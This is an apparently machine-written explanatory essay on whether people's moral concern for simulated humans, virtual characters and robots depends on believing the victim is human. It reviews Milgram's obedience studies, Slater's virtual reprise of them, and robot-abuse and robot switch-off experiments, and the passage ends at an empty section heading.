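# Does Moral Concern for Simulated Humans Depend on Believing They Are Human?

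## What it would mean for concern to depend on belief

Psychologists and moral philosophers both study moral concern for simulated humans. In the basic case, a person presses a button and a humanlike figure on a screen screams. The person may flinch, feel guilty, refuse to press again, or carry on without much interest. Psychologists try to find out which features of the situation cause these reactions, and in particular whether the reactions depend on what the person believes the figure to be. Philosophers ask whether anyone owes the figure anything.

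A simulated human is any computer-made being that looks or acts like a person, whether or not it feels anything. Examples include video game characters and animated figures in virtual reality. Moral concern means caring about harm to a being for that being's own sake. Someone who stops pressing a button that appears to harm a simulated human only because the noise is unpleasant, or because a supervisor is watching, shows no moral concern in this sense, even though the behaviour looks the same.

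### Four beliefs about the figure

A person who says "it isn't real" about the screaming figure could be denying any of several things. They could be denying that the figure is a biological human, such as a woman on camera in the next room, or that it is conscious or sentient and screams because it feels pain. They could also be denying that the figure exists outside a story. Readers who grieve for a character in a novel believe that the character is human and suffers in the story, but they know that the character never existed. Or the person could be denying that a human is controlling the figure, as a player controls an avatar in an online game. The player is conscious, but harm to the avatar causes the player at most some annoyance.

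These beliefs are easiest to separate in the case of emulations. An emulation is a simulated human made by copying the working structure of a brain in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes this from simulation in a narrower sense, where a model matches a system's outputs without necessarily reproducing their internal causes. The report's example of such a simulation is a language model trained on one person's diary. The model can imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it will most likely make up an answer. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

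Human emulations remain hypothetical. Researchers have built models of the whole fruit fly brain that reproduce known circuit dynamics, but as of 2025 no method could record single spikes from more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once. Anyone who believed that the figure on the screen was a perfect emulation would believe that it was real, that it was not a biological human and that nobody was operating it. Whether it felt pain would still be an open question. Zanichelli and colleagues leave consciousness out of their survey, and a model could meet their definition of an emulation whether or not it felt anything.

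A creature is conscious if it has experiences, so that there is something it is like to be that creature. Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. In *Sentience and Moral Status*, the philosopher David Chalmers notes that other writers often use "sentience" to mean consciousness in general, which makes it easy to overlook the possibility of a being that consciously sees and thinks but never enjoys or suffers anything.

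The belief that a figure is conscious is hard to measure because ordinary people do not reason in terms of consciousness. Reuter, in *Experimental Philosophy of Consciousness*, argues that English has no everyday word for it. In a large database of children's conversations, he found one use of the term and 4,348 uses of "hurt". Researchers therefore ask about particular states, and the answers vary with the state. In an experiment by Sytsma and Machery that Reuter reviews, laypeople mostly agreed that a robot saw red (5.15 on a seven-point scale) but mostly denied that it felt pain (2.54). The useful question to ask people about the screaming figure is whether it can feel pain.

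A human body also does not guarantee mind attribution, psychologists' term for judging that a being has a mind. Sytsma and Snater asked participants to imagine an exact physical duplicate of their own body, including the brain. When asked whether the duplicate would feel pain if injured, participants gave an average rating of 4.25 out of seven, barely above the midpoint. Reuter points out that the study included no comparison question about physical traits, so some of the doubt may be about the copying rather than the duplicate's mind.

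In practice the four beliefs tend to change together. Participants in Mel Slater's study of a virtual learner, who gave electric shocks to a woman they knew was computer-generated, had reason to reject all four. An experimenter who tells participants that a figure is "only a program" probably weakens them all at once, so a drop in concern after that instruction shows that at least one of the beliefs matters without showing which one.

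### Four possible answers

If concern depends on believing that the victim is human, people would show little concern for any figure they think is computer-made, however vivid the description of its suffering, and strong concern once they think a live person is on the screen. They would treat an emulation that felt exactly what a human feels roughly as they treat a cartoon character.

If concern follows the belief that the victim is sentient, the word "human" should affect concern only by changing how much people think the victim can feel. Two figures that participants think equally capable of pain should receive equal concern, whatever material their minds run on. People should stop feeling concern for a lifelike figure once they are convinced it feels nothing, and start feeling it for a program they are convinced suffers. To separate this answer from the previous one, an experimenter has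 to vary the belief that the victim is sentient independently of the belief that it is human, for example by describing a digital being that suffers as we do.

A person might also respond to appearance, whatever she believes. In that case, a screaming animation should upset her even if she knows it is an animation, and a suffering being with no face or voice should leave her unmoved even if she believes that it suffers. The philosopher Tamar Gendler coined the word "alief" for an automatic response to how things appear that can persist even when it conflicts with what one believes. For example, someone standing on a glass floor high above the street may tremble even though she knows the floor is safe.

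The remaining possibility is that concern depends on what the victim actually is. This is hard to defend as a claim about the person pressing the button, because facts about the victim can affect her only through what she sees, hears or learns from others. If two people have the same beliefs and see identical pictures, there is no reason to expect them to react differently merely because one picture was filmed and the other animated. The claim can be tested when a third party judges the act. As in psychologists' experiments on attempted and accidental harm, an observer can know the truth about a victim while reading about someone who is mistaken about it. If the observer's judgement depends on what the victim actually is, she should condemn someone who unknowingly hurts a real woman by pressing the button more than someone who presses it maliciously but hurts nobody.

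Each of these answers may be right about a different reaction. A person can tremble at the scream because of how it sounds, then rate the act as harmless because of what she believes.

### Belief and fact

The table combines what the person pressing the button believes about the victim with what is actually true of the victim. She presses the same button and hears the same scream in every cell.

| | The victim can suffer | The victim cannot suffer |
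|---|---|---|
| She believes that it can | She knows that the figure is a live woman on a video link | She takes an animation for a live woman |
| She believes that it cannot | She takes a live woman on a video link for an animation | She knows that the figure is a character in a video game |

Only the two cases in which belief is mistaken can show whether a judgement follows belief or fact, because in the others the two agree. The table also depends on somebody knowing which column a victim belongs in. That is a reasonable assumption for a live woman or a present-day game character, but less so for an emulation. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, calls the moral status of even animal emulations uncertain and proposes a principle of analogy for judging how to treat them.

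The columns are meant to capture moral status. As a first approximation, Chalmers says that a being has moral status if it matters for its own sake in moral decisions. It has full status if it matters as much as ordinary humans do and in the same way, and partial status if it matters to any extent. Theories differ on whether any kind of consciousness is enough or a being must be able to feel pleasure and pain, but under all of them, a being neither gains nor loses moral status because an onlooker changes her mind.

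So a finding about what causes people's concern doesn't establish who deserves it. A survey showing that nearly everyone was indifferent to emulations would describe the respondents. Slave owners were often indifferent to the people they enslaved, and their indifference was no evidence that those people felt nothing. Drawing a conclusion about emulations from the survey requires a further premise. One candidate is that moral status consists in other people's caring, which would imply that the pain of a victim whom everyone overlooked doesn't matter. A more modest premise is that people's reactions are a fairly reliable sign of who has moral status.

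That modest premise makes the experiments somewhat relevant to the philosophy. Philosophers rely on intuitive reactions. Chalmers, for example, argues for his view partly from his judgements about which of two beings one should save from a runaway trolley. If experiments showed that reactions to simulated humans depend almost entirely on how realistic the face is, we would have reason to trust such reactions less, since few people would defend facial realism as a ground for moral status. If the reactions depended on beliefs about suffering, that objection would not apply, though the beliefs could still be false.

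### How researchers measure concern

Psychologists cannot observe moral concern directly, so they ask people how wrong an act was or how much blame the agent deserves, watch whether people refuse to do harm, or record the body's stress response.

Malle (2021), in *Moral Judgments*, a review of the field, argues that judgements of wrongness and blame are about different things. People who judge wrongness typically consider an intentional action and the reasons behind it. When assigning blame, they also consider the outcome and whether the agent could and should have prevented it. In studies that compare the two, outcomes affect judgements of blame more than judgements of wrongness. So if the woman at the button mistakes a live victim for an animation, an observer might call pressing it barely wrong and still blame her for not checking. However, Malle also cites studies in which participants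 gave nearly the same ratings for wrongness and blame. A more recent review by Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026), *Mental states*, supports the general point that the weight people give to mental states varies between judgements of wrongness, blame and punishment.

Another drawback of using blame to measure concern for a victim is that blame is directed at the agent. If a man tortures game characters, people may condemn him for what this suggests about him, without thinking that he has wronged the characters.

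Refusal to harm seems closer to moral concern itself, but what people do can differ from what they call acceptable. Francis, Terbeck and colleagues (2017), in *Simulating Moral Actions*, gave 40 students written dilemmas in which physically harming one person would prevent a greater harm. Half of them judged whether the act was acceptable. The other half chose in a simulation, either pushing a robotic handle forward against a resistance that felt like a soft object to carry out the harm, or pulling it back to refuse. The acting group chose the harm in 54 per cent of cases on average, while the judging group called it acceptable in 33 per cent. When asked whether they would do it, the judging group said yes in 41 per cent of cases, and the difference from the acting group narrowly missed statistical significance. An experimenter who counted only refusals would have concluded that people object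 to such harm less than their moral judgements suggest. However, the groups were small, and everyone knew that the handle could not injure anyone.

The body can react to harm that people know is fake. *Simulating Murder* (Cushman, Gray and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment that assigned 108 volunteers to perform pretend violence, watch it, or perform harmless actions requiring similar effort. The violence included hitting a plastic pipe under an actor's trouser leg with a hammer, firing a replica gun in his face and smacking a realistic baby doll against a table. The experimenter stressed each time that no harm would occur. The researchers tracked total peripheral resistance, an index of how much blood vessels constrict under stress. Just before the action, it rose by an average of 75 units in those about to perform the violence, 34 in those about to watch it and 29 in those about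 to do something harmless. The researchers excluded 33 people from this analysis because of faults and implausible readings.

In self-reports, however, performers and watchers did not differ significantly, though both felt worse afterwards than the harmless group. Cushman and colleagues reason that sympathy for an imagined victim should affect watchers as much as performers, so the performers' extra constriction probably reflects an aversion to the action itself. A racing pulse in front of a virtual victim is therefore weak evidence of concern for that victim's sake. Miller and Cushman (2013), in *Aversive for Me, Wrong for You*, argue that this kind of aversion also contributes to people's moral condemnation of others. Pressing a button does not resemble violence, and Cushman and colleagues suggest that such actions may not trigger the aversion even when the harm is real and known. If so,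 the reaction in the opening scene comes mostly from the scream.

To compare results across such different measures, researchers use an effect size such as Cohen's d. This is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, the typical spread of scores within a group. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. For the gap between 54 and 33 per cent in the experiment by Francis and colleagues, d is roughly 0.95, which is large, though with 20 people in each group the true value could plausibly be between about 0.3 and 1.6.

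Mediation analysis estimates how much of one variable's effect on another passes through a third. Suppose that participants rate kicking a figure at 6 out of 7 for wrongness when it is labelled "human" and at 4 when it is labelled "robot", and that they also think the robot less able to feel pain. If the gap shrinks from 2 points to 0.5 once the analyst holds the pain ratings constant, three quarters of the label's effect appears to pass through mind attribution. The analysis cannot establish this, because the experimenter assigned the labels at random but only measured the pain ratings. Participants may have credited the figure with pain because they disapproved of the kick. Malle finds the same weakness in research on blame, where a single piece of information sets off several inferences and the results often fit more than one theory. Telling some participants that the figure can feel pain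 and others that it cannot gives stronger evidence, because it changes the belief directly.

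## Shocking a learner believed real and one known to be virtual

In 1961 and 1962, the psychologist Stanley Milgram ran experiments at Yale University to find out whether ordinary people would hurt a stranger because a scientist told them to. Some participants believed the stranger was really in pain and others doubted it, so researchers can compare the two groups. Decades later, Mel Slater and his colleagues repeated the procedure with a victim that every participant knew was computer-generated.

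### Milgram's procedure

Russell (2024), in *Stanley Milgram's Obedience Studies*, describes the version of the experiment that became Milgram's standard. A rigged draw made the volunteer the "teacher" and an actor the "learner". The experimenter strapped the learner into a chair, where he mentioned a mild heart condition, and then took the teacher to the next room to sit at a shock generator with 30 switches running from 15 to 450 volts. For each wrong answer the learner gave on a memory test, the teacher had to give him a shock 15 volts stronger than the last.

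The learner received no shocks. The teacher heard recordings of him complaining, then screaming from 300 volts and falling silent after 345. If the teacher hesitated, the experimenter gave scripted prompts that began with "Please continue" and ended by telling him that he had no other choice. In this version 65 per cent of participants continued to 450 volts.

Teachers were much more likely to stop when they could hear signs of the learner's suffering. In a pilot version, they could neither see nor hear the learner once the shocks began, and nearly everyone continued to the end. When Milgram then had the learner kick the wall at 300 and 315 volts, the share who continued fell to 65 per cent. The experimenter had told both groups that the shocks were real. However, Russell argues that the wall also made it harder for teachers to be sure of this, so the kicks may have stopped them by upsetting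 them or by convincing them that the shocks were real.

### Who believed the shocks were real

Milgram reported that 80.1 per cent of participants later said they had thought the shocks were "fully" or "probably" real. Critics doubted this from the start. In 1968 the psychologists Martin Orne and Charles Holland argued that participants would have assumed, however vaguely, that Yale would not let anyone be seriously harmed in its laboratory. A participant who assumed this could ignore the screams and still care about the learner.

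Milgram's assistant, Taketo Murata, studied how belief related to obedience, but Milgram never published the analysis. Perry, Brannigan and colleagues (2020) revisited it in *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*. They reported that in 18 of 23 variations of the experiment, people who fully believed they were inflicting pain gave weaker shocks on average than people who did not. If belief made no difference and each variation was equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would occur about 1% of the time.

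*Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments cast doubt on his claims* (Dolan, 2019) describes the reanalysis of 656 questionnaires that participants completed after the experiment. Across all the variations, 56 per cent of participants refused at some point to continue. Gina Perry, the historian who led the work, told Dolan that people who believed the learner was in pain were two and a half times more likely to refuse. She concluded that many of them stopped to spare him.

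If she is right, Milgram's participants showed more concern for the learner than his headline figure suggests, and their concern depended partly on whether they believed he was suffering. Nobody in the experiment had reason to doubt that the learner was human, so the result does not show how people would treat a victim they believed to be suffering but not human.

However, participants described their beliefs afterwards. A man who had continued to 450 volts despite the screams had an obvious motive to say he never thought the shocks were real. A man who had stopped had a motive to say he believed they were, because stopping was to his credit only if he thought someone was being hurt. These motives would produce the pattern that Perry and colleagues found even if both men had believed the same thing during the experiment. Continuing may also have caused doubt, since those who went to the end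 had longer to notice anything odd about the recordings and more reason to hope they were fake.

Hollander and Turowetz listened to 91 interviews recorded right after the sessions, 46 with participants who had gone to the maximum shock and 45 with participants who had refused. According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, the obedient group's most common explanation, given by 72 per cent, was that the learner had not really been harmed. Just under 60 per cent said that they had been following instructions. The participants had not had years to justify their actions, but they could still have come up with an excuse in the few minutes before the interview.

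It is also unclear what participants had been told before they answered the questionnaire. Russell, drawing on Perry's archival work, says that about 600 of them left the laboratory thinking they had given real shocks. The staff had apparently told most participants only that the machine was calibrated for mice and small rats, so the learner had been in less pain than he seemed. But in Scientific American's *Milgram's Infamous Shock Studies Still Hold Lessons for Confronting Authoritarianism*, Laura Niemi, Edouard Machery and John Doris write that Milgram told participants the shocks were fake and then asked what they had believed. Either message could have affected how participants remembered their own doubts.

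Doris, Niemi and Machery reject the view that Milgram's participants mostly saw through the deception, which they call the incredulity hypothesis and discuss at length in *True believers* (2024). They report in Scientific American that obedient and disobedient participants expressed very similar levels of belief, which is hard to reconcile with Perry's account. The count of 18 variations out of 23 gives only the direction of the differences, so they could all be small, but being two and a half times more likely to refuse is not a small difference. Until someone settles the disagreement, Milgram's data offer only moderate support for the claim that belief in the learner's pain made people stop.

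Belief in the shocks was also a matter of degree. Russell describes a version of the experiment in which participants brought a friend or relative to be the learner, and only 15 per cent gave every shock. One participant said he did not believe the shocks were real. When the experimenter asked why he did not finish, then, he replied, "I can't take that chance." His refusal shows that the possibility that a victim is suffering can be enough for concern, at least when the victim is a friend. A later section discusses whether participants who doubted the shocks deserve less blame for continuing.

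### A learner everyone knew was virtual

*A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments* (Slater, Antley and colleagues, 2006) removed the uncertainty by telling participants, who were staff and students at University College London, that the learner was a virtual character. Each participant sat at a desk in a "Cave", a small room with computer images projected onto three walls and the floor. Glasses gave the images depth, and a tracker adjusted them as the participant's head moved. The learner, a woman of about 30, sat behind a virtual partition. She breathed, changed expression and looked at the participant, but her appearance was not realistic enough for anyone to mistake her for a real person.

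The participant read out a cue word followed by four others, and the learner had to pick the one that went with the cue. She answered wrongly or not at all on 20 of 32 trials. Each time, the participant turned up the voltage on a shock machine and pressed a button, which set off a buzz. The researchers told participants that they wanted to see whether discomfort would improve the virtual character's memory. Nobody questioned this, although it makes little sense for a virtual character.

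The researchers divided the participants into two groups. Twenty-three saw and heard the learner throughout. She showed growing discomfort, said she had never agreed to this, and at one point shouted for the experiment to stop. At the second-to-last shock, her head slumped forward and she stopped responding. The other 11 participants saw her for a few seconds during introductions before the partition closed. After that, her answers appeared as text, and she never protested. If participants asked the experimenter what to do, he said it was best to continue but that they could stop whenever they wanted.

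| | Saw and heard her (23 people) | Text only (11 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped before the last shock | 6 | 0 |
| Wanted to stop, including those who did | 12 | 1 |
| Average heart rate at rest, early in the task and late in the task (beats per minute) | 70.2, 74.4, 78.0 | 77.7, 82.0, 78.7 |
| Median self-rating of bodily arousal, before and during the task | 7.6, 14.8 | 12.1, 17.4 |
| Median wait before declaring her silence "incorrect" at question 28 | 23 seconds | 7 seconds |
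| Repeated question 28 after she gave no answer | 8 | 0 |

Most of the six people who stopped did so near the end. Three gave 19 of the 20 shocks, and the others gave 18, 16 and 9. In groups this small, six people stopping in one group and none in the other is weak evidence by itself. By an exact test, a gap at least as unlikely would arise about 15% of the time if seeing and hearing the learner made no difference. The researchers also excluded a participant from the visible group who had stopped after five shocks, so the true rate of stopping may have been slightly higher. For comparison, of the hundreds of people in the virtual reality experiments Slater's group had run, no more than about five had withdrawn, all because the equipment made them feel sick.

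The result for wanting to stop is stronger, with a corresponding probability of about 0.01. Everyone who wanted to stop said it was because they felt bad about what was happening. Five of the 12 in the visible group said they knew Milgram's work well, and they may have wanted to stop because they knew which response people admire. Knowledge of Milgram had no statistically significant effect on the answers, but with 34 participants the analysis could easily have missed an effect.

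The researchers also measured skin conductance, which rises with sweating and so reflects arousal. It was higher in the visible group around the shocks. The groups were similar during the early shocks and diverged during the later ones, when the visible learner was protesting. Both groups pressed the same button and heard the same buzz, so neither the movement nor the noise can explain the difference. For the same reason, the aversion to performing a harmful action that Cushman and colleagues measured with hammers and replica guns cannot easily explain it either.

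Average heart rates were almost the same in the two groups by the end of the task, but they had risen from rest by about eight beats a minute in the visible group and one in the text group, which had started with a higher heart rate. Around the shocks, heart rate rose and its variability fell in the visible group, a pattern associated with stress, while the text group showed no significant change. The self-ratings differed least between the groups. The median rose by 7.2 points in the visible group and 5.3 in the text group. The increase was statistically significant only in the visible group, but the text group had just 11 people and so needed a larger change to reach significance.

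Participants' behaviour towards the learner was more revealing. Under the written rules, silence counted as a wrong answer, and the experimenter repeated this aloud when the learner first refused to reply. When the learner stared back in silence at question 28, people in the visible group still waited, in one case for 78 seconds. One called out "Hello? Hello?" and then, apparently worried, told the experimenter that the learner wasn't answering. In interviews, many said their reactions had surprised them, and some said they could continue only by reminding themselves that nothing was really happening.

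The experiment varied what people saw and heard, but all 34 knew that the learner was virtual, so the differences between the groups cannot have come from some of them thinking that she was a real woman. This is evidence against the simplest form of the view that concern depends on believing the victim is human, at least if distress and reluctance count as concern. But the study had no group that believed she was real, so it cannot show how much more people would have minded if they had. Milgram's results do not show this either, because his learner protested far more violently and his experimenter told people that they had no choice, while Slater's reminded them that they could leave.

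The comparison also changed several things at once, since the hidden learner had no face or voice and never asked to stop. Slater and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know what would have happened if she had protested in text, or if participants had heard her without seeing her. Words such as "I don't want to continue" may account for much of the effect. The visible learner always looked human, so the study cannot show whether a human appearance is necessary. Christoph Bartneck's work with a robot learner, covered in the next section, helps with this question.

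Slater's findings weaken one argument that Milgram's participants believed the shocks were real. Niemi, Machery and Doris ask why those participants would have been so upset if they had thought the shocks were fake. Slater's participants knew for certain that the shocks were fake, and many were upset anyway. They were less upset than Milgram's, so extreme distress may still be a sign of belief, but sweating and nervous laughter are not enough to establish it.

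### Helping the learner

Two of Slater's participants admitted to stressing the correct answer as they read out the words, to help the learner. Gonzalez-Franco, Slater and colleagues measured this directly in *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication* (2018). Forty male students took the teacher's role in an updated version of the simulation, in which the learner was a young man wearing a sweatshirt with their university's insignia. Six quit. The researchers recorded each participant's voice and compared how loudly he read the correct word with the average for the other four.

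The correct word appeared on the screen in capital letters, which might lead anyone to say it louder. To check this, the researchers later asked another 20 men to read the same words in the same virtual room with no learner present. The main participants stressed the correct word more than these controls did. The researchers put the probability that this difference was greater than zero at 0.99 for participants they had first asked to think about the value of science, and at 0.90 for those they had asked to think about being a student.

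This suggests that people can try to protect a virtual learner even while they keep shocking him. But the researchers did not assign people to the control group at random, and its members were about five years older on average. More importantly, people tend to speak more expressively to a listener than to an empty room. A better control group would have spoken to a learner who received no shocks, so that participants had a listener but no reason to protect him.

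Participants also waited longer before the last two shocks than before the others. Those who had thought about science probably helped the learner more and hesitated longer, but their reported stress rose less, by an average of 15.8 points compared with 28.7. Gonzalez-Franco and colleagues suggest that people who had tried to help felt less responsible when the learner still got the answer wrong. They came up with this explanation after seeing the results and describe it as tentative.

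PsyPost's *Audio tapes reveal mass rule breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (2026) describes an analysis of Milgram's recordings that gives a less flattering picture of the people who obeyed. The analysis measured how often participants departed from the procedure. Those who obeyed did so most often by reading the next question over the learner's screams, which would have made it harder for him to hear. Participants who eventually refused broke the rules less often while they were still complying. Those who read over the screams may have been callous, or they may have been trying to drown out a sound they found unbearable.

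### Concern for her or personal distress

Participants in the virtual experiments may also simply want the noise to end. A participant who stresses the correct answer helps the learner avoid a shock, but he also avoids hearing a scream. Psychologists distinguish empathic concern, a feeling directed at the other person's welfare, from personal distress, one's own discomfort at seeing suffering. Only empathic concern is moral concern. Someone in personal distress would be as content to leave the room as to see the suffering stop.

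Marcus Cheetham and colleagues addressed the question in 2009 with a brain-imaging study based on the virtual Milgram experiment. *Is it the real deal?*, a review of research on virtual characters, reports that seeing the virtual person in pain produced a stronger brain response in participants who were more prone to personal distress, meaning that they found suffering hard to bear. The study found no such link with empathic concern, or compassion.

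The finding concerns differences between people, so the participants may still have cared about the learner. If they all felt a similar amount of concern, it would not show up as a correlation, and brain-imaging studies often have too few participants to detect modest correlations. But the finding is another reason not to interpret bodily arousal as concern for the learner's sake.

The long silences are harder to explain by personal distress alone. Someone who only wanted to escape an unpleasant scene could have said "incorrect", pressed the button and moved on, or left. Waiting 23 seconds in front of a woman who will not speak prolongs the discomfort. The wait makes more sense as an attempt to give her another chance, although someone who dreaded hearing her scream again might also have waited.

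### Why people react to a figure they know is virtual

Gendler's notion of alief fits much of this. The participant believes that the learner is a computer image, but she also has an alief whose content is roughly "woman in pain, awful, take your hand off the button". This explains why participants reacted even though they knew the learner was virtual, and why they reacted more strongly when they could see and hear her. It also explains why they had to keep reassuring themselves that she wasn't real, since people don't usually need to remind themselves of what they believe.

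Slater and colleagues propose a similar idea, contrasting participants' explicit knowledge that nobody was in pain with an "implicit knowledge" that their actions were distressing something. "Alief" seems a better term than "implicit knowledge", because people cannot know something false, and as far as anyone can tell the virtual learner felt nothing.

Not every reaction was automatic. Some participants told the interviewers that they felt bad because they thought "what if it were real?" People can start or stop imagining this at will, so the reaction is more like grieving for a character in a novel than trembling on a glass floor. In a pilot version with a learner programmed to show no discomfort, one of three participants said he saw signs of it and felt uneasy about continuing. He may have imagined her suffering from what he knew about electric shocks.

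Virtual reality researchers would explain the results by presence, the tendency to respond to virtual events as if they were real. Slater and colleagues argue that their participants were unlike a horror film audience, who may scream but do not expect to affect the plot. In the Cave, what participants did changed what happened to the learner. That difference is real, but presence defined this way only describes the reactions, and Slater and colleagues say that the mechanisms behind it are largely unexplored. Presence competes with alief as an explanation only if we add the claim that immersion produces the reaction. Immersion alone cannot explain why the two groups differed, since both sat in the same Cave. It also isn't necessary for every such reaction, since people report guilt over what they do in ordinary video games. To test the claim, researchers would need to show the same protesting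 learner on a flat monitor to people who could still shock her.

Habit best explains the small courtesies. When the learner asked participants to speak up, they invariably did. People who get no answer to a question usually wait and then ask again, and they may do the same with a virtual woman simply out of habit. Text on a screen triggers these conversational routines less, which would explain why nobody in the text group repeated a question. But habit doesn't explain the racing hearts or the wish to stop. It is also only partly a rival to alief as an explanation, because Gendler counts both habitual and innate responses as aliefs. For this question, it matters whether a response includes any feeling about the learner, and a habit of repeating unanswered questions need not include any.

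The remaining alternative explanation is that participants wanted to behave well in front of the experimenter. He sat just behind the participant's right shoulder, and the staff, who had introduced one of themselves as a professor, were very serious throughout. A participant might hesitate because he did not want a professor to think him cruel. Sweat and heart rate are hard to fake, but embarrassment affects both. The experimenter also sat beside participants in the text group, but their results do not rule this explanation out, because nobody looks cruel for pressing a button when the learner does not complain.

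On the other hand, the experimenter had asked everyone to continue, so anyone who wanted only to please him should have pressed the button promptly. But Gonzalez-Franco and colleagues found that students they had encouraged to identify with science seemed to help the learner more. The researchers suggest that such people see both the experimenter and the learner as partners in the study, whom they should treat decently. If so, a participant can want both to do well in the experiment and to be kind to the learner, and the experimenter's presence may strengthen both wishes. None of these studies tested whether a participant would still wait for the learner to answer when he was alone with her and nobody was watching.

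## Harming a robot or chatbot known to be a machine

Slater's virtual learner looked and sounded like a woman, which may be why people minded hurting her. Christoph Bartneck and his colleagues in Eindhoven had already tried a less humanlike victim, a robot, and every participant gave it the maximum shock. Participants in later studies were more reluctant. Some refused to switch off a robot that asked them not to, and many turned down money rather than hurt a chatbot, although most participants doubted that the machine could suffer.

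### A robot in the learner's place

In *The Media Equation* (1996), Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass claimed that people treat computers and other media as social actors, following the same rules as they do with other people. *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018) cites experiments in which people applied gender stereotypes to computers and followed human norms of politeness when giving them feedback. A few cues, such as language and interactivity, are apparently enough to prompt these responses. Reeves and Nass argue that because only humans showed rich social behaviour for thousands of years, the brain is not used to telling real social cues from fake ones. On this view, people can respond socially to a computer without believing that it has feelings, much as in Gendler's cases of alief.

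Bartneck, Chioke and colleagues (2005), in *Robot Abuse*, reasoned that if this claim held without limit, people would be as cruel to a robot as to a human. Each of 20 students and employees of their university sat at a table with a robot on it. The experimenter said the robot had a new emotional learning algorithm that was sensitive to electricity. The participant had to teach it 20 word combinations and punish its mistakes with rising shocks, as in Milgram's procedure, even if the robot refused to continue. The robot could show emotions on its face, and its arms shook harder as the voltage rose. It begged the participant in a synthesised voice to stop and complained that its circuits could not handle the voltage. If participants wanted to stop, the experimenter urged them up to three times to go on.

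All 20 participants continued to 450 volts. Bartneck and colleagues compared this with Milgram's third experiment, "Proximity", in which 40 per cent of participants went that far and the average last shock was 315 volts. Proximity is the closest match because the learner sat in the same room as the participant, and the robot was on the table in front of the participant. The better-known figure of 65 per cent comes from versions with the learner in another room.

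The gap between 100 and 40 per cent is far too large to be due to chance, but the two groups differed in more than their victims. Milgram's participants were Americans in the early 1960s, and Bartneck's were at a Dutch technical university four decades later. Bartneck's participants also knew from the start that the robot might refuse and that they should ignore it. They had some reason to think the shocks were useful, because the algorithm supposedly learned from them.

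Bartneck and colleagues say that participants showed compassion for the robot but always continued when the experimenter urged them to. They report no measure of this compassion, so their result shows how people behave under pressure. A participant who felt sorry for the robot would have scored 450, the same as one who felt nothing. In Slater's experiment, where participants knew that they could leave, six of the 23 who saw the virtual woman stopped early. They may have cared more about her than Bartneck's participants cared about the robot, or they may have found it easier to stop.

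### Killing a robot with a hammer

Bartneck and Hu (2008), in *Exploring the abuse of robots*, acknowledged that the shock experiment could not measure abuse worse than a 450-volt shock. They therefore asked 25 industrial design students to kill a Crawling Microbug, a cheap toy robot that moves towards light. In the "smart" version, both light sensors were set to their highest sensitivity, so the robot followed a flashlight easily. In the "stupid" version, one sensor was set to its lowest sensitivity, so the robot kept veering to one side.

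The experimenter said that the study was testing genetic algorithms, which develop better robots over many generations by passing on the traits of successful ones. After a participant had guided the robot with a flashlight for three minutes, a laptop sounded an alarm and announced that the robot was not intelligent enough. The experimenter then gave the participant a hammer and told them to kill the robot before it could pass on its genes. If participants hesitated, the experimenter told them that this was absolutely necessary for the study, and all of them eventually did it.

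Participants hit the stupid robot about three times as often as the smart one. If the robot's intelligence had no effect, a difference at least this large would still occur about 4.5 per cent of the time. The evidence is therefore weak, especially because the researchers analysed several measures of destruction. The smart and stupid robots did not differ significantly in how badly they were damaged or how many pieces they broke into.

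It is also unclear what fewer blows mean. A participant who felt for the robot might tap it reluctantly, which takes many blows, or finish it off with one hard blow to spare it. Bartneck and Hu saw both patterns on video. Participants may also have hit the smarter robot less because they assumed it cost more. Bartneck and Hu suggest instead that it seemed "sort of alive", but they did not ask participants how alive it seemed. An earlier experiment by Bartneck and other colleagues gives this idea some independent support, because people took three times as long to switch off a robot that had made intelligent and agreeable suggestions during a game. The delay before the first blow would have been a better measure of reluctance, but a camera fault lost the sound for two thirds of the participants, which the researchers needed to measure the delay.

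On the few usable recordings, almost everyone laughed while destroying the robot. Bartneck and Hu compare this with the nervous laughter of Milgram's participants, one of whom later called it a reaction to having to hurt somebody. They think the students faced a milder version of the same dilemma, and several of the students' comments support this. One said, "I didn't like to kill the poor boy," and another called the robot innocent. But the students may also have laughed because they found it funny to be told by a serious-looking adult to kill a toy before it reproduced, so their laughter is poor evidence of concern without other signs that they were distressed rather than amused.

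### A robot that asks to stay on

The experimenter pressed people to do harm in both of Bartneck's experiments, but Horstmann and colleagues gave their participants a choice. They analysed data from 85 participants, mostly students, who each spent about ten minutes alone with Nao, a small humanoid robot. Nao helped them plan a week's activities and then asked questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. It chatted and joked about itself with half of the participants, and kept to the task in polite, impersonal language with the rest. The experimenter, hidden in another room, chose Nao's replies from a script.

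Afterwards a voice on the loudspeakers said that the data needed saving and that participants could switch the robot off if they wanted to. Nao begged 43 of them not to, saying it was scared that it would never get bright again. Thirteen of the 43 left it on, compared with one of the 42 whose robot stayed silent. A difference this large would arise by chance less than 0.1 per cent of the time.

Those who did switch the robot off took an average of 10 seconds if it had pleaded and 4.7 seconds if it had said nothing. This delay is a less convincing sign of concern than the refusals. After a plea, people took an average of 14.4 seconds to switch off the impersonal robot and 6.2 seconds to switch off the friendly one, although Horstmann and colleagues had expected them to hesitate longer over the friendly robot. A plea for mercy is more surprising from a robot that has just been recording answers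 in a flat voice, so participants may just have needed time to work out what was happening. Times in the impersonal group also varied so widely that a few very slow people could account for much of the difference.

The 14 people who left the robot on could give more than one reason. Eight felt sorry for it, and six did not want to act against its will. Others said that they had been free to choose, wondered whether it would keep interacting with them, or worried about doing something wrong. One man wrote that a good human does not want to make anything or anyone afraid. Answers like his are hard to classify, since he mentions both the robot's fear and the kind of person he wants to be.

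Participants knew that Nao was a robot, but some may have thought it could be afraid. The researchers asked how alive it seemed but left those answers out of their analysis. Even if all eight people who felt sorry for the robot believed it was afraid, most of those who heard its plea still switched it off.

### Paying people to hurt a chatbot

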